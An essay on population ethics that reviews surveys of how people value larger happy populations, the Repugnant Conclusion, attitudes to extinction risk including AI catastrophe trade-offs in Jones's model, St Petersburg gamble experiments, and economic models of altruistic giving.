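Their method relies on the fact that the average child's mother has more children than the average woman. If three women have 0, 2 and 4 children, the average is 2. Four of the six children have a mother with 4 children and two have a mother with 2, so the average child's mother has 3.3. If family size is partly genetic, the next generation will tend to have more children than the last. The rise equals the gap between the two averages multiplied by the heritability, the share of the variation in family size that is due to genes.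 Animal breeders use the same equation to predict how fast a trait will change in a herd.

Studies of twins and families in modern populations mostly put the heritability of fertility between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. With the spread of family sizes they assumed, the gap is always one child, so the birth rate rises by 0.3 children per generation if nothing else changes. They projected a world birth rate of 2.21 and a population of 12.4 billion by the end of this century, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion without the genetic effect. They also cite American research that found heritabilities of 0.24 to 0.76 for the number of children people want, consider ideal or expect to have.

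Collins's *Fertility is going to go up* (2013) proposed that a recent rise in births in developed countries was the start of a return to rates above replacement. The fertility rate in high-income countries has since fallen, from 1.56 in 2019 to 1.44 in 2023 in the FRED series. Selection may be raising fertility as predicted, but too slowly to offset a cultural change that is lowering it. *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, notes that the projection assumes the birth rate would otherwise soon settle near replacement, and that other researchers think it could fall much further.

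High fertility also has to last from one generation to the next. If the women of a religious community have four children each but more than half of those children leave and have small families, the community shrinks. The Amish, a North American Christian group that rejects much modern technology, keep most of their children and have been doubling in number about every 20 years. There are now roughly 400,000 Amish, and at that rate there would be 8 billion in less than 300 years. But birth rates have been falling in most high-fertility groups, and nobody knows whether any group could keep its way of life while growing 20,000-fold.

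Selection would not necessarily make anyone want an ever larger humanity. It could just as well favour people who are careless about contraception or who find partners early. Even a strong genetic taste for children might be a taste for five instead of two, which is still satiable. If every couple in every generation raised three children, each generation would be 50% larger than the last. Leaving aside travel times, their descendants could fill 10²² solar systems with a hundred billion people each in about 4,000 years, without any couple wanting more than three children.

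## Do people think a larger happy population is better?

Family size is very weak evidence of how large people want humanity to be, so a few psychologists and economists have asked people to compare imaginary populations. Most respondents thought that adding one happy person would make the world better. But on average, they did not prefer a civilisation of ten billion happy people to one of a billion.

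Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) report the largest set of experiments, nine online studies with Americans, in *Population ethical intuitions*. They give a total of 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for each study add up to 4,776, of whom 4,191 passed the checks.

### What the size of a population could be worth

Philosophers have proposed several rules for comparing populations of different sizes. Totalism ranks populations by total well-being, so ten billion happy people are ten times as good as one billion equally happy people. A totalist's preferences are therefore linear in the number of people. Averagism ranks populations by well-being per person, which makes these two populations equally good.

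Another view is that creating happy people is neither good nor bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* recounts his argument that a world with a small, hardy population struggling against the elements would be as desirable as one with thriving cities and far more people, if the people in both were similarly happy. Many philosophers find this neutrality appealing but still think it is bad to create someone who will be miserable, a combination of views known as the asymmetry.

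An averagist or a follower of Narveson could be satisfied with a population the size of a village, while a totalist would always want more happy people. Two other views fall in between. On a variable-value view, each extra happy person adds value, but less as the population grows, so value is concave in numbers. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if it is better than some threshold, and the value of lives above the threshold rises in proportion to their number, as it does for a totalist.

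Both averagism and totalism have consequences that most people dislike. If ten people are in agony, averagism implies that adding an eleventh in slightly less agony would make things better because it raises the average. Totalism implies that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of perfectly happy people. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. It would be surprising if ordinary people followed either rule consistently.

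### One more happy person

In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues asked 369 people to imagine one new person joining either an empty world or a world of ten billion people whose lives were neither good nor bad overall. Respondents rated the change from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference.

| Person added | To an empty world | To a world of ten billion |
|---|---|---|
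| Extremely happy | 5.64 | 4.74 |
| Neutral | 4.25 | 4.04 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.38 | 3.14 |

These averages don't fit neutrality about happy people, since respondents thought that adding an extremely happy person improved both worlds. Averagism can't explain them either, because one blissful person among ten billion raises the average too little to notice. Respondents didn't simply want more people, since they thought that adding a neutral person made almost no difference to the full world. They also rated adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy one was bad, which goes against the asymmetry.

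The happy person made less difference to the full world than to the empty one. This suggests that extra people matter less when there are already many, but it doesn't show how quickly their value falls. If value were logarithmic, the ten-billion-and-first person would add roughly a ten-billionth as much as the first, but anyone who saw even that tiny improvement would have to choose 5 or more to report it. A totalist might also reasonably choose a lower number for the full world than for the empty one, because one person is such a small part of it.

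In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) asked about a more familiar decision, whether a couple with two children should have a third. Respondents said which facts should count morally for or against it. Nearly three-quarters thought that a very happy life for the child would count in favour and that a life full of suffering would count against. Only 15 per cent thought that the suffering counted but the happiness didn't, according to Caviola and colleagues. In a further experiment, each respondent was told how good the child's life would be on a ladder from 0 to 10. People were more likely to count a 9 in favour than a 7, so they cared how good the life would be, not just whether it would be bad.

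Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, objected that confounding factors make the study invalid. A possible one is that a happy child is also good for its parents and siblings. Spears had tested for this by telling some respondents that everyone except the child would be equally well off either way, and this had no effect on the answers. In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears adds that the asymmetry conflicts with combinations of other well-supported principles. That is a reason to reject the asymmetry, but it isn't evidence about how many people believe it.

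People who considered the happy life first were more likely to give the asymmetrical answer than people who considered the miserable one first. This difference appeared mainly among those who did badly on a short test of careful thinking. So for some people, the view that happy lives count is weak enough that changing the order of the questions can change their answer.

All this concerns one person at a time, so it leaves open whether the value of an extra life fades as the numbers grow.

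### A thousand, a million or a billion

In their Study 3a, Caviola and colleagues tested whether the preference for a larger happy population fades. The 789 respondents read about pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size, one being ten times as large as the other. Everyone in both was equally happy, with a life "filled with bliss and joy". The civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources, the environment or overpopulation. Respondents rated which they would prefer if only one could exist, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). A separate group compared civilisations in which everyone was unhappy. Afterwards, both groups compared civilisations in which everyone's life was exactly neutral.

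| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Someone with linear preferences should always favour the larger happy civilisation, and so should someone with logarithmic preferences, who values each tenfold increase equally. Someone whose preferences have a low ceiling should prefer ten thousand people to a thousand but hardly care about the difference between one billion and ten billion. Only someone whose preferences peak should choose the smaller civilisation. The average rating for happy civilisations fell steadily and ended slightly below 4, as if the average person's preferences peaked somewhere between a million and ten billion people.

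People disagreed a lot, though. The standard deviation for the largest happy pair was 1.99, and it would be 2 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven answers. Many people must have clearly preferred ten billion, and many others one billion. So the average preference can peak at some population size even if many individuals' preferences don't.

When lives were neutral, so that happiness was not at stake, respondents still preferred 10,000 people to 1,000, and one billion to ten billion, much as they did when everyone was happy. If we subtract the neutral ratings from the happy ones, happiness raised support for the larger civilisation by 0.47 points for the smallest pair, 0.35 for the middle pair and 0.23 for the largest, a small effect that shrank as the numbers grew. Most of the fall from 5.12 to 3.71 therefore seems to come from a general feeling that a civilisation can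 be too big. The subtraction is rough, because it treats every step on the rating scale as equal, and half the people who rated neutral lives had just been thinking about misery.

People may prefer ten thousand neutral lives to one thousand because a thousand people might struggle to keep a culture going or to survive an epidemic. Caviola and colleagues found that the median answer for the ideal size of an unhappy civilisation was 100 rather than 0, and suggest that some people may want humanity to continue. A fairly small population can satisfy wishes like these.

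Caviola and colleagues give the median ideal size of a happy civilisation as 1.5 million people in their results and 1 million in their discussion. Even the higher figure is less than one five-thousandth of the world's present population. Respondents may not have thought much about their answers. They had just seen six sizes ranging from a thousand to ten billion, and anyone without a firm opinion who picked something in the middle, counting in powers of ten, would have answered around 3 million.

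Respondents also did not know whether other people would exist elsewhere. Someone who thinks a million is the right size for a civilisation might be delighted by a galaxy with a billion such civilisations. That person has a satiable preference about the size of a community and perhaps an insatiable one about the total number of people.

These answers also conflict with the experiment on adding one person, where respondents thought it good to add a happy person to a world of ten billion. If adding each further happy person is also good, then twenty billion people must be better than ten billion, regardless of what people say when they compare the two directly. The same problem arises with ideal lifespans, because people who name 120 years would probably want another year when they reached 120. The two experiments aren't exactly parallel, because the ten billion existing people in the one-person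 experiment had neutral lives and the happy newcomer stood out.

### Crowding

Many people find it hard to imagine ten billion people who aren't short of space. Caviola and colleagues left out 38 respondents who said they had not accepted the assumptions about resources and overpopulation, but several of the others still mentioned crowding in their comments.

Aron Vallinder ran into the same problem when he surveyed 403 college-educated Americans as research for a book by MacAskill. He asked them to choose between a civilisation with one billion people in every generation and an otherwise identical one with ten billion. The average answer was 3.56 on the same seven-point scale, close to the 3.71 in Study 3a, even though respondents had just read a passage in favour of creating as many good lives as possible without making existing people worse off.

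Of the 74 people who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 25 said it would have more resources and 22 said it would be less crowded. Another 10 mentioned overpopulation and 8 mentioned the environment. The question had ruled out all these problems.

Disbelief probably doesn't explain every answer, since another 125 people had no preference. Some may have been weighing extra happiness against crowding, but others probably saw no point in nine billion more people. Vallinder's figures imply that between 18 and 32 per cent of respondents leaned towards the larger civilisation, and between 37 and 51 per cent towards the smaller. Only 23 people strongly preferred ten billion because more people would be happy.

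The same respondents were keener on humanity spreading to other solar systems, giving an average of 4.71 out of 7 when asked whether they hoped it would happen. Among the 75 most enthusiastic, 35 found the idea exciting or hoped for discoveries, 28 thought it necessary for survival, and only one mentioned that more people would get to exist. So someone can want humanity to reach other stars without wanting a much larger population.

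An earlier study found more support for large populations. In *Making people happy or making happy people?*, Spears (2017) asked people to rank populations of ten billion or "many more", whose lives were bad, good or excellent. Caviola and colleagues report that 46 per cent thought the larger population better when the lives were excellent, but only 35 per cent did when they were good. When the lives were bad, 69 per cent thought the smaller population better. Some of these respondents also worried about overpopulation. They could also have taken "many more" to mean eleven billion or a trillion.

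People might answer this way if they think a life must exceed a critical level of wellbeing, somewhere above merely good, before adding it improves the world. Extra excellent lives would then improve the world, but extra good ones wouldn't. Concern about crowding could produce the same gap, though, because people are less likely to imagine crowding when a life is described as excellent than when it is described as good.

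### More people or better lives?

In other experiments, Spears had people choose between smaller populations with higher incomes and larger ones with lower incomes. Participants valued income, but they were also more likely to choose an option if its population was larger. Spears concluded that many participants thought more people living good lives could be better, as long as average well-being fell little or not at all.

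Caviola and colleagues studied the same trade-off using a happiness scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. In Study 3b, about half of the 825 respondents chose between 4,000 people at +60 and 6,000 people at +40, then made the same choice with millions and billions of people. Total happiness is equal in each pair, so a totalist should have no preference. Respondents strongly favoured the smaller, happier population. Their average answer was 2.28, where 4 meant indifference, and it was almost the same for thousands, millions and billions.

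When asked, only 47 per cent of participants said the totals were equal. About two-thirds of those comparing happy populations got the totals wrong, as did about three-quarters of those comparing unhappy ones. More than a third gave the total for 4,000 people as 60, the level of a single person. But people who got all the sums right had the same preference, so poor arithmetic can't fully explain it.

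Preferring a smaller, happier population doesn't show that someone's desire for more people has a limit. For someone with a critical level of 20, 4,000 people who are each 40 points above that level add up to 160,000 points, while 6,000 people who are each 20 points above it add up to 120,000. This person will choose the smaller population but still want as many people as possible at any given level of happiness above 20.

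Study 3c is better evidence, because the totals differed enormously. One civilisation always had 1,000 people at +100. Respondents preferred a civilisation of 100,000 people at +90, had no clear preference on average when the 100,000 were at +70, and preferred the original thousand when they were at +50. They still preferred the thousand to a million or even a billion people at +50. Making the larger population ten thousand times bigger raised the average rating by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Telling respondents to think carefully made them somewhat more favourable to the larger populations.

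A critical level could explain this only if it were about 50 or more, because at any noticeably lower level a billion people at +50 would easily outweigh a thousand at +100. That would be a very demanding threshold, since +50 is halfway from a neutral life to the greatest bliss imaginable. But respondents may have understood +50 differently, since 50 out of 100 is barely a pass in many exams. Of the 622 people recruited, 159 could not say what level 0 meant, and most of those thought it meant extreme unhappiness. Caviola and colleagues excluded all 159, but the rest may still have pictured a mediocre life at +50. Scope insensitivity could also contribute, since a million and a billion people are equally hard to picture.

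Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, reports an unpublished British survey of 198 people who faced a similar choice between more lives and longer ones. Sixty-nine per cent preferred 2 million people living for 100 years to 64 million living for 75 years, although the second world contains 24 times as many years of life. The preference began to change once lives reached 150 years. In one comparison, only 52 per cent chose the smaller population when its members lived for 200 years. Perhaps people want more lives mainly once each life is long enough, just as someone with quasilinear preferences turns to moral goods once their own needs are met. This is little more than a guess, because the survey was small.

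Allanson and Robson (2024), in *Estimating Public Preferences on Population Health Ethics*, studied people's choices instead of asking for ratings. They asked 115 British adults to divide an imaginary health budget between two groups of a few million people. In some rounds, one group would exist only if the participant chose to create it, and spending on that group left less for the people who already existed. The researchers then identified the rule that best fitted each participant's choices. About 63 per cent acted as if they wanted to maximise total welfare, and 22 per cent average welfare. More than half also seemed to want new people to reach some minimum level of health.

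That is many more totalists than in the American surveys. This may be because participants were making concrete decisions about health, or because hardly anyone thinks a few million people is too many. In Study 3a, too, the average respondent preferred ten million happy people to one million. People who act like totalists when they create a few million lives might still see little value in adding a billion people to a population of nine billion.

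### Do people have real preferences about this?

An anonymous reviewer for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, praises the experiments but thinks that their utilitarian framework overlooks much of what makes human lives go well (*Evaluation 2 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, 2025). According to Reinstein's summary of The Unjournal's two reviews, the same reviewer doubts that people who have never chosen between populations have a settled view to report. Respondents might say whatever seems respectable, or answer almost at random because the survey forces them to accept a happiness scale they don't believe in.

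Some of the data suggest that the answers aren't random. When Caviola and colleagues let people say that a question made no sense or that they didn't know, fewer than 2 per cent did. In Study 3a, people who favoured the larger civilisation in one pair also tended to favour it in the others. But the same people could contradict themselves within minutes.

The clearest case comes from Study 3d, in which some respondents compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at −90. The two groups would live too far apart ever to meet. On average, respondents leaned towards the second civilisation, even though it only adds people in terrible suffering. When Caviola and colleagues then asked them in general terms, they said it was bad to add unhappy people, even people less unhappy than the rest. Of those who judged unhappy populations, 35 per cent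 gave a general answer that contradicted their choices. They had probably compared how good each civilisation looked as a whole, without asking whether the second group should exist. People may have judged a billion happy people against ten billion in the same way.

The other reviewer, Stijn Bruers, was only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry. Reinstein quotes his suggestion that people's answers may depend on which other populations they can choose from. Someone who prefers a large population to a small one might change their mind after seeing that the same reasoning leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

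Caviola and colleagues also paid their respondents only about 40 cents each and recruited them for eight of the nine studies through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where many people click through surveys carelessly. Random clicking would pull average ratings towards 4, which could make a preference look weaker than it is, but could not by itself make support for larger happy civilisations fall as the numbers rose. Cultural differences are harder to allow for, so it is unclear how far the results apply outside the United States. Someone from a country that fears depopulation might feel differently about nine billion more people than someone who grew up with warnings about overpopulation. Reinstein looked for follow-up work and found none, and the two British studies asked different questions.

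### Suffering in a larger population

Study 3a described a civilisation in which everyone would be equally happy, but any real population is likely to include some people who suffer. Respondents tended to give suffering more weight than happiness. Caviola and colleagues asked what percentage of a world's people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. The average answer was 76 per cent when happiness felt like falling in love and unhappiness like torture. When both were mild and equally intense, the average was 62 per cent, although the most common answer was 51 per cent.

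The wording may exaggerate this difference. In a review that Reinstein quotes, Bruers points out that nobody asked what share of people would have to be unhappy for the world to be bad overall. If people would also require a clear majority to be unhappy before calling the world bad, they may just be reluctant to call a mixed world either good or bad.

As the civilisations in Study 3a grew, respondents became less enthusiastic about larger happy ones and more averse to larger unhappy ones, so the imbalance seemed to increase with size. The growing aversion may reflect a dislike of size rather than a feeling that misery matters more as it multiplies, because respondents also disliked very large neutral civilisations. Compared with neutral civilisations, misery lowered support for the larger civilisation by 1.61 points in the smallest pair and 1.16 in the largest. The bottom of the scale may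 also have limited how much lower the ratings could go.

If some people do care about misery in proportion to its amount, while their concern for happy lives levels off, then by their preferences a vast civilisation is worth having only if it contains almost no misery. Suppose the value of happy people has a ceiling of 1 and reaches half of that at 10 billion people, as in the ceiling formula N / (N + 10 billion). Suppose also that one person in a thousand is miserable, and that each billion miserable people subtracts 0.1, without limit. A civilisation of 100 billion people is then worth about 0.9. At 10 trillion the suffering cancels out the happiness, and at 100 trillion the total is about −9. The advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering makes a similar argument, based on Study 3a, in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*.

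## Would people risk a modest good future for a vast one?

A gamble can show how much better people think a civilisation of ten billion is than one of one billion, because the more they value the larger future, the worse the odds they should accept for it. Asking them to compare the two directly shows only which they prefer.

Linear preferences lead to extreme choices. In *No Easy Eutopia*, published by Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and ends in extinction otherwise. If the near-best future is 10²² times as large as the common-sense utopia, the gamble is worth 10¹⁷ common-sense utopias on average, so a person with linear preferences should take it.

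No published survey seems to have offered people a choice like this and varied the size of the larger future. The evidence comes from related questions, and most of it shows that people are very unwilling to risk extinction, with much less evidence about why.

### How much risk would people accept from AI?

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

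Refusing a 1% risk of catastrophe is very cautious. For someone who has 40 years left to live and would have 60 if all went well, taking the risk would raise their expected remaining years from 40 to 59.4, assuming a catastrophe would kill everyone at once. Some of those who refused may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, or thought it wrong to risk other people's lives.

In the same survey, 80 per cent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. These answers don't show whether people's preferences are satiable or linear. A person who wants humanity to fill the galaxies should also welcome the delay, because 50 years is negligible compared with the billions of years at stake.

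Other polls address the question less directly. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that 61 per cent of the national security professionals surveyed thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the highest they would accept for American leadership in AI. But the survey defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths, about one person in 800, which humanity would survive. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but people can worry about a risk and still accept it for a large enough benefit.

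### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Derek Parfit proposed a way to find out how much people value humanity's future. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was greater because only the last ends humanity's future.

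Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked the public a version of this question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the latter were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". If value is measured by choices between gambles, their answer means that they would prefer the 80 per cent catastrophe for certain to a 50–50 chance of no catastrophe or extinction.

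Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third group read a reminder that humanity could recover from near-extinction and have a long future. A fourth read that survivors would eventually enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

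| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – |
| Utopian future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget about the future unless reminded of it. Among 71 people who saw reducing extinction risks as the most important cause, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad in the basic version and 95 per cent did in the utopian one. In both samples of the general public, people who did better on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

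The utopian version is good evidence that most people care about the future for reasons beyond the welfare of those now alive. If their answers are consistent, they would let a catastrophe kill over six billion people rather than take an even chance of losing that future. But the answers don't show whether a larger utopia would matter more to them, because someone who thought ten thousand happy years were as good as ten billion could answer the same way. The text also made the future both longer and better, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The gap between the utopian version and the simple reminder suggests that quality mattered a good deal.

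### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Economists can calculate how much risk a person should accept for greater wealth, given a value for η. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a society that can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use permanently raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but carries a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. Jones made up the 1 per cent figure to illustrate the trade-off.

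One more year of use raises people's consumption by 10 per cent in every later year, but carries a 1 per cent chance of losing all those years. So they should continue until a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. For Americans today, a typical value for a year of life is $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, a ratio of about 6. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods become less valuable to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable.

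How rich they are by then depends on η. If value is logarithmic, the ratio rises by 1 each time consumption is multiplied by about 2.7. Consumption must therefore grow 55-fold for the ratio to rise from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance that everyone dies. At η = 2, the ratio is 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, so it reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years, with a 4 per cent chance that everyone dies.

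Jones also asks how much risk would be worth taking to get unlimited consumption immediately instead of ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year. The table adds results from his formulas for two of the more careful estimates of η, 1.26 from happiness surveys and 1.5 from British data.

| η | Growth in consumption before stopping | Total risk of extinction accepted | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited consumption |
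|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 33% | anything short of certainty |
| 1.26 | 3.7-fold | 12% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 2.3-fold | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.6-fold | 4% | 7% |
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 2% | 3% |

The last column shows the effect of a ceiling on the value of life. At η = 2, if death has a value of 0 and life today has a value of 6, a life of infinite wealth has a value of only 7. Gaining infinite wealth would therefore justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death if consumption would otherwise stay the same. Ordinary growth would bring people closer to the ceiling anyway, which halves the justified risk.

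The one-in-three result depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk, though. If that risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, people should stop when the ratio reaches 5. It is already 6, so they should never start, even if value is logarithmic. Poorer people should accept more risk, because they have more to gain from growth. By the same formula, people who consume half as much as the average American should accept a risk of about 11 per cent at η = 2.

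*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) addresses the same question and compares estimates of the actual risk. In March 2026, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI responsible for about 3 percentage points. In the version of Jones's model where AI brings 10 per cent growth instead of unlimited consumption, the highest acceptable risk is 35 per cent when η is just above 1, 5 per cent when it is 2 and 2 per cent when it is 3. Economists disagree about η by enough to change whether the forecast risk is worth taking.

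### Why longer lives change the answer

A successful AI might also cure diseases. If it halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 5 to 29 per cent at η = 2 and from 2 to 26.5 per cent at η = 3.

Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". The value of extra consumption is capped, but an extra year of life is worth as much as any other equally comfortable year, apart from a discount for how far off it is. Without that discount, doubling everyone's lifespan would double the total years lived, which would justify an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

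Caring more about the distant future can therefore raise or lower the risk people would accept. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no extra years, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk at η = 2 from 7 to 3 per cent, because a longer future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to over 90 per cent.

These results assume that people want more years without limit, which may be wrong. In Hornsey and colleagues' survey of ideal lives, the typical person wanted to live to only 120, even with a pill that kept them young. Someone whose desire for more years levels off at that age would accept much less risk for a 200-year life than Jones's model implies.

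The model also can't show whether people would take risks for a larger humanity. In its simplest version, the number of people makes no difference, because everyone shares both the gain and the danger. Jones also notes that the model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so they should accept less risk than the table suggests.

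### The St Petersburg gamble

Experiments with money can show how people treat small chances of enormous prizes when nobody's life is at stake. In the St Petersburg gamble, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713, a casino tosses a coin until it comes up heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), so the total is infinite.

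Hardly anyone will pay much to play. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt (2009) had people bid real money for a gamble of this kind, and most bids were less than twice the smallest prize, which would be under $4 in the version above.

Such low bids can't be explained just by an extra dollar being worth less to people the richer they are, which is the classic explanation from Bernoulli's cousin Daniel. Someone with $1,000 should still pay about $11 if value is logarithmic, and about $9.50 if η is 2, which puts a ceiling on value. The ceiling matters little here because a few dollars barely change anyone's wealth. A logarithm gives a price as low as $4 only if people consider the winnings alone and ignore everything else they own.

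People may also ignore tiny probabilities, but someone who disregarded every result less likely than one in a thousand should still pay $9. Or they may doubt that the casino could pay the largest prizes. But even if the casino had only $1 million, the gamble would be worth about $21, and it would be worth just $4 only if the casino could pay no more than $8. Someone with $1,000 and an η of 2 who also ignored tiny probabilities and doubted the casino should still bid about $8.

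Hayden and Platt also varied the gamble in hypothetical questions. Limiting the number of tosses, which removes the largest prizes, had only a weak effect on bids, so people can't have been counting on those prizes much. Bids rose in proportion to the smallest prize, although a fixed ceiling on the value of money should have held them back. People also bid a lot more when they could play repeatedly. Hayden and Platt think people bid roughly the median result, which is what they would win on a typical play.

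The economists James Cox, Vjollca Sadiraj and Bodo Vogt offered people versions of the St. Petersburg game with at most nine coin tosses, for slightly less than the expected winnings. Many refused, even though the top prize was about 500 euros, which the experimenters could obviously pay and which was too little to satiate anyone.

If people judge a gamble by its typical result, they will turn down a 10 per cent chance of a future that fills the galaxies, however much they want that future, because the typical result is extinction. This is a reason to distrust refusals at long odds as evidence of how much people want a vast future.

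### The people already alive

Even someone who values a future in proportion to its size might refuse to gamble on a larger one, because the gamble endangers people now alive. Suppose they value the survival of everyone alive today as much as 100 common-sense utopias. They can have one common-sense utopia for certain, or take a 10 per cent chance of a future 100 times as large, with immediate extinction otherwise. They would refuse the gamble, because the certain option is worth 101 to them (100 for the people alive today and 1 for the future) and the gamble is worth 20 (a tenth of 200). If the extinction would happen only after everyone now alive had died of old age, they would accept, because the 100 would be safe either way and the gamble would be worth 110.

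A large enough prize should overcome this. If the larger future were 10²² times the size, this person would take even the first gamble. To keep refusing, they would have to value today's people more than 10²¹ times as much as a whole common-sense utopia. But some people think no prize justifies gambling with other people's lives, and they would refuse whatever the shape of their preferences.

In the sterility version of Parfit's question, nobody is killed, and more people found extinction uniquely bad than in the original version, though the increase in the American sample could have been due to chance. Sterility would still harm people now alive, since many of them would lose the chance to have children.

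A better question would remove any risk to people the respondent could care about personally. It might say that everyone now alive will have a long and happy life whatever happens, and so will their children and grandchildren. In 300 years, a natural event that nobody can influence will decide humanity's future. Respondents would choose between common-sense utopia for certain and a gamble. If the gamble succeeded, humanity would have the same kind of society on many more planets, with no crowding. If it failed, the last generation would live out full lives and not want children. Respondents would give the lowest chance of success they would accept, and the size of the larger future would vary between groups of respondents.

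The shapes from the first table in the opening section predict these answers:

| Size of the larger future | Linear | Logarithm | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | 92% | 92% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 79% | 91% |
| 1 million times | 0.0001% | 65% | 91% |
| 10²² times | 1 in 10²² | 33% | 91% |

One question about a future ten times as large would be enough to identify people with linear preferences. Distinguishing logarithmic preferences from those with a low ceiling requires questions about much larger futures, so it is important to vary the size. None of the comparisons needs a tiny probability, because people with linear preferences would already stand out in the first row.

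Some people may be torn between several views. In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who divides their belief equally between three views. Two of them value common-sense utopia at 0.8, and the third, which is linear, values it at almost nothing. The average is 0.53, so this person should want a chance of about 54 per cent before gambling. This figure assumes that the best feasible future has a value of 1 on every view, and other ways of comparing the views can give the linear one much more weight. The chance this person requires would stop falling once the larger future was about a thousand times the size, whereas for someone with logarithmic preferences it would keep falling.

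Respondents might still refuse because the word "extinction" frightens them. A second question could leave the word out and offer either ten happy planets for certain or an even chance of one planet or a hundred. Someone with linear preferences should take the gamble, which gives 50.5 planets on average. Someone with a low ceiling should take the ten, and someone who values planets logarithmically should be indifferent between the two options.

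## Does altruism grow with the size of the good that can be done?

A person who needs nothing more may still want to help others, and that wish could use any amount of resources, but it doesn't have to. Someone who only wants to relieve poverty and illness will have nothing left to do once nobody is poor or ill. Making a fixed number of people richer also does less and less good if they value each extra dollar less than the last. An altruist's preferences are linear in resources only if the billionth person matters to them as much as the first, and either there is always someone else to help or creating new happy people counts as helping.

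Charitable giving shows what people will sacrifice for others. But a donor may want to see good done or to be the one who does it, and these motives lead to different predictions about giving in a much richer world.

### Two motives for giving

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, put both motives into one model. In it, a person's utility depends on three things:

U(x, G, g)

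Here x is what a donor spends on themselves, g is their own gift, and G is the total the charity receives from everyone. A pure altruist cares about x and G, but not about who gives the money. A warm-glow giver cares about x and g, because they want the satisfaction of giving. An impure altruist cares about all three.

Economists can in principle use taxes to distinguish pure altruists from warm-glow givers. Suppose the government takes $1 from a donor and passes it to the charity they support. A pure altruist cuts their gift by $1, because this restores the combination of personal spending and total charity funding they had chosen before. A warm-glow giver reacts as they would to losing $1 in any other way. If they normally give 5 per cent of their income, they cut their gift by 5 cents. Economists call this reduction in giving crowd-out.

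If a stranger gives the extra dollar instead, it costs the donor nothing. A pure altruist responds as if they had received $1 and already given it away. If they would normally give only 5 cents of an extra dollar, they cut their own gift by 95 cents, while a warm-glow giver doesn't cut theirs at all.

However, a pure altruist responds to a stranger's gift in this way only if their concern for the cause is concave. An altruist who values the total in proportion to its size spends money on themselves until another dollar would do more good at the charity, then gives away the rest. A stranger's gift doesn't change how much they give. The table compares three hypothetical donors who all value their own consumption logarithmically.

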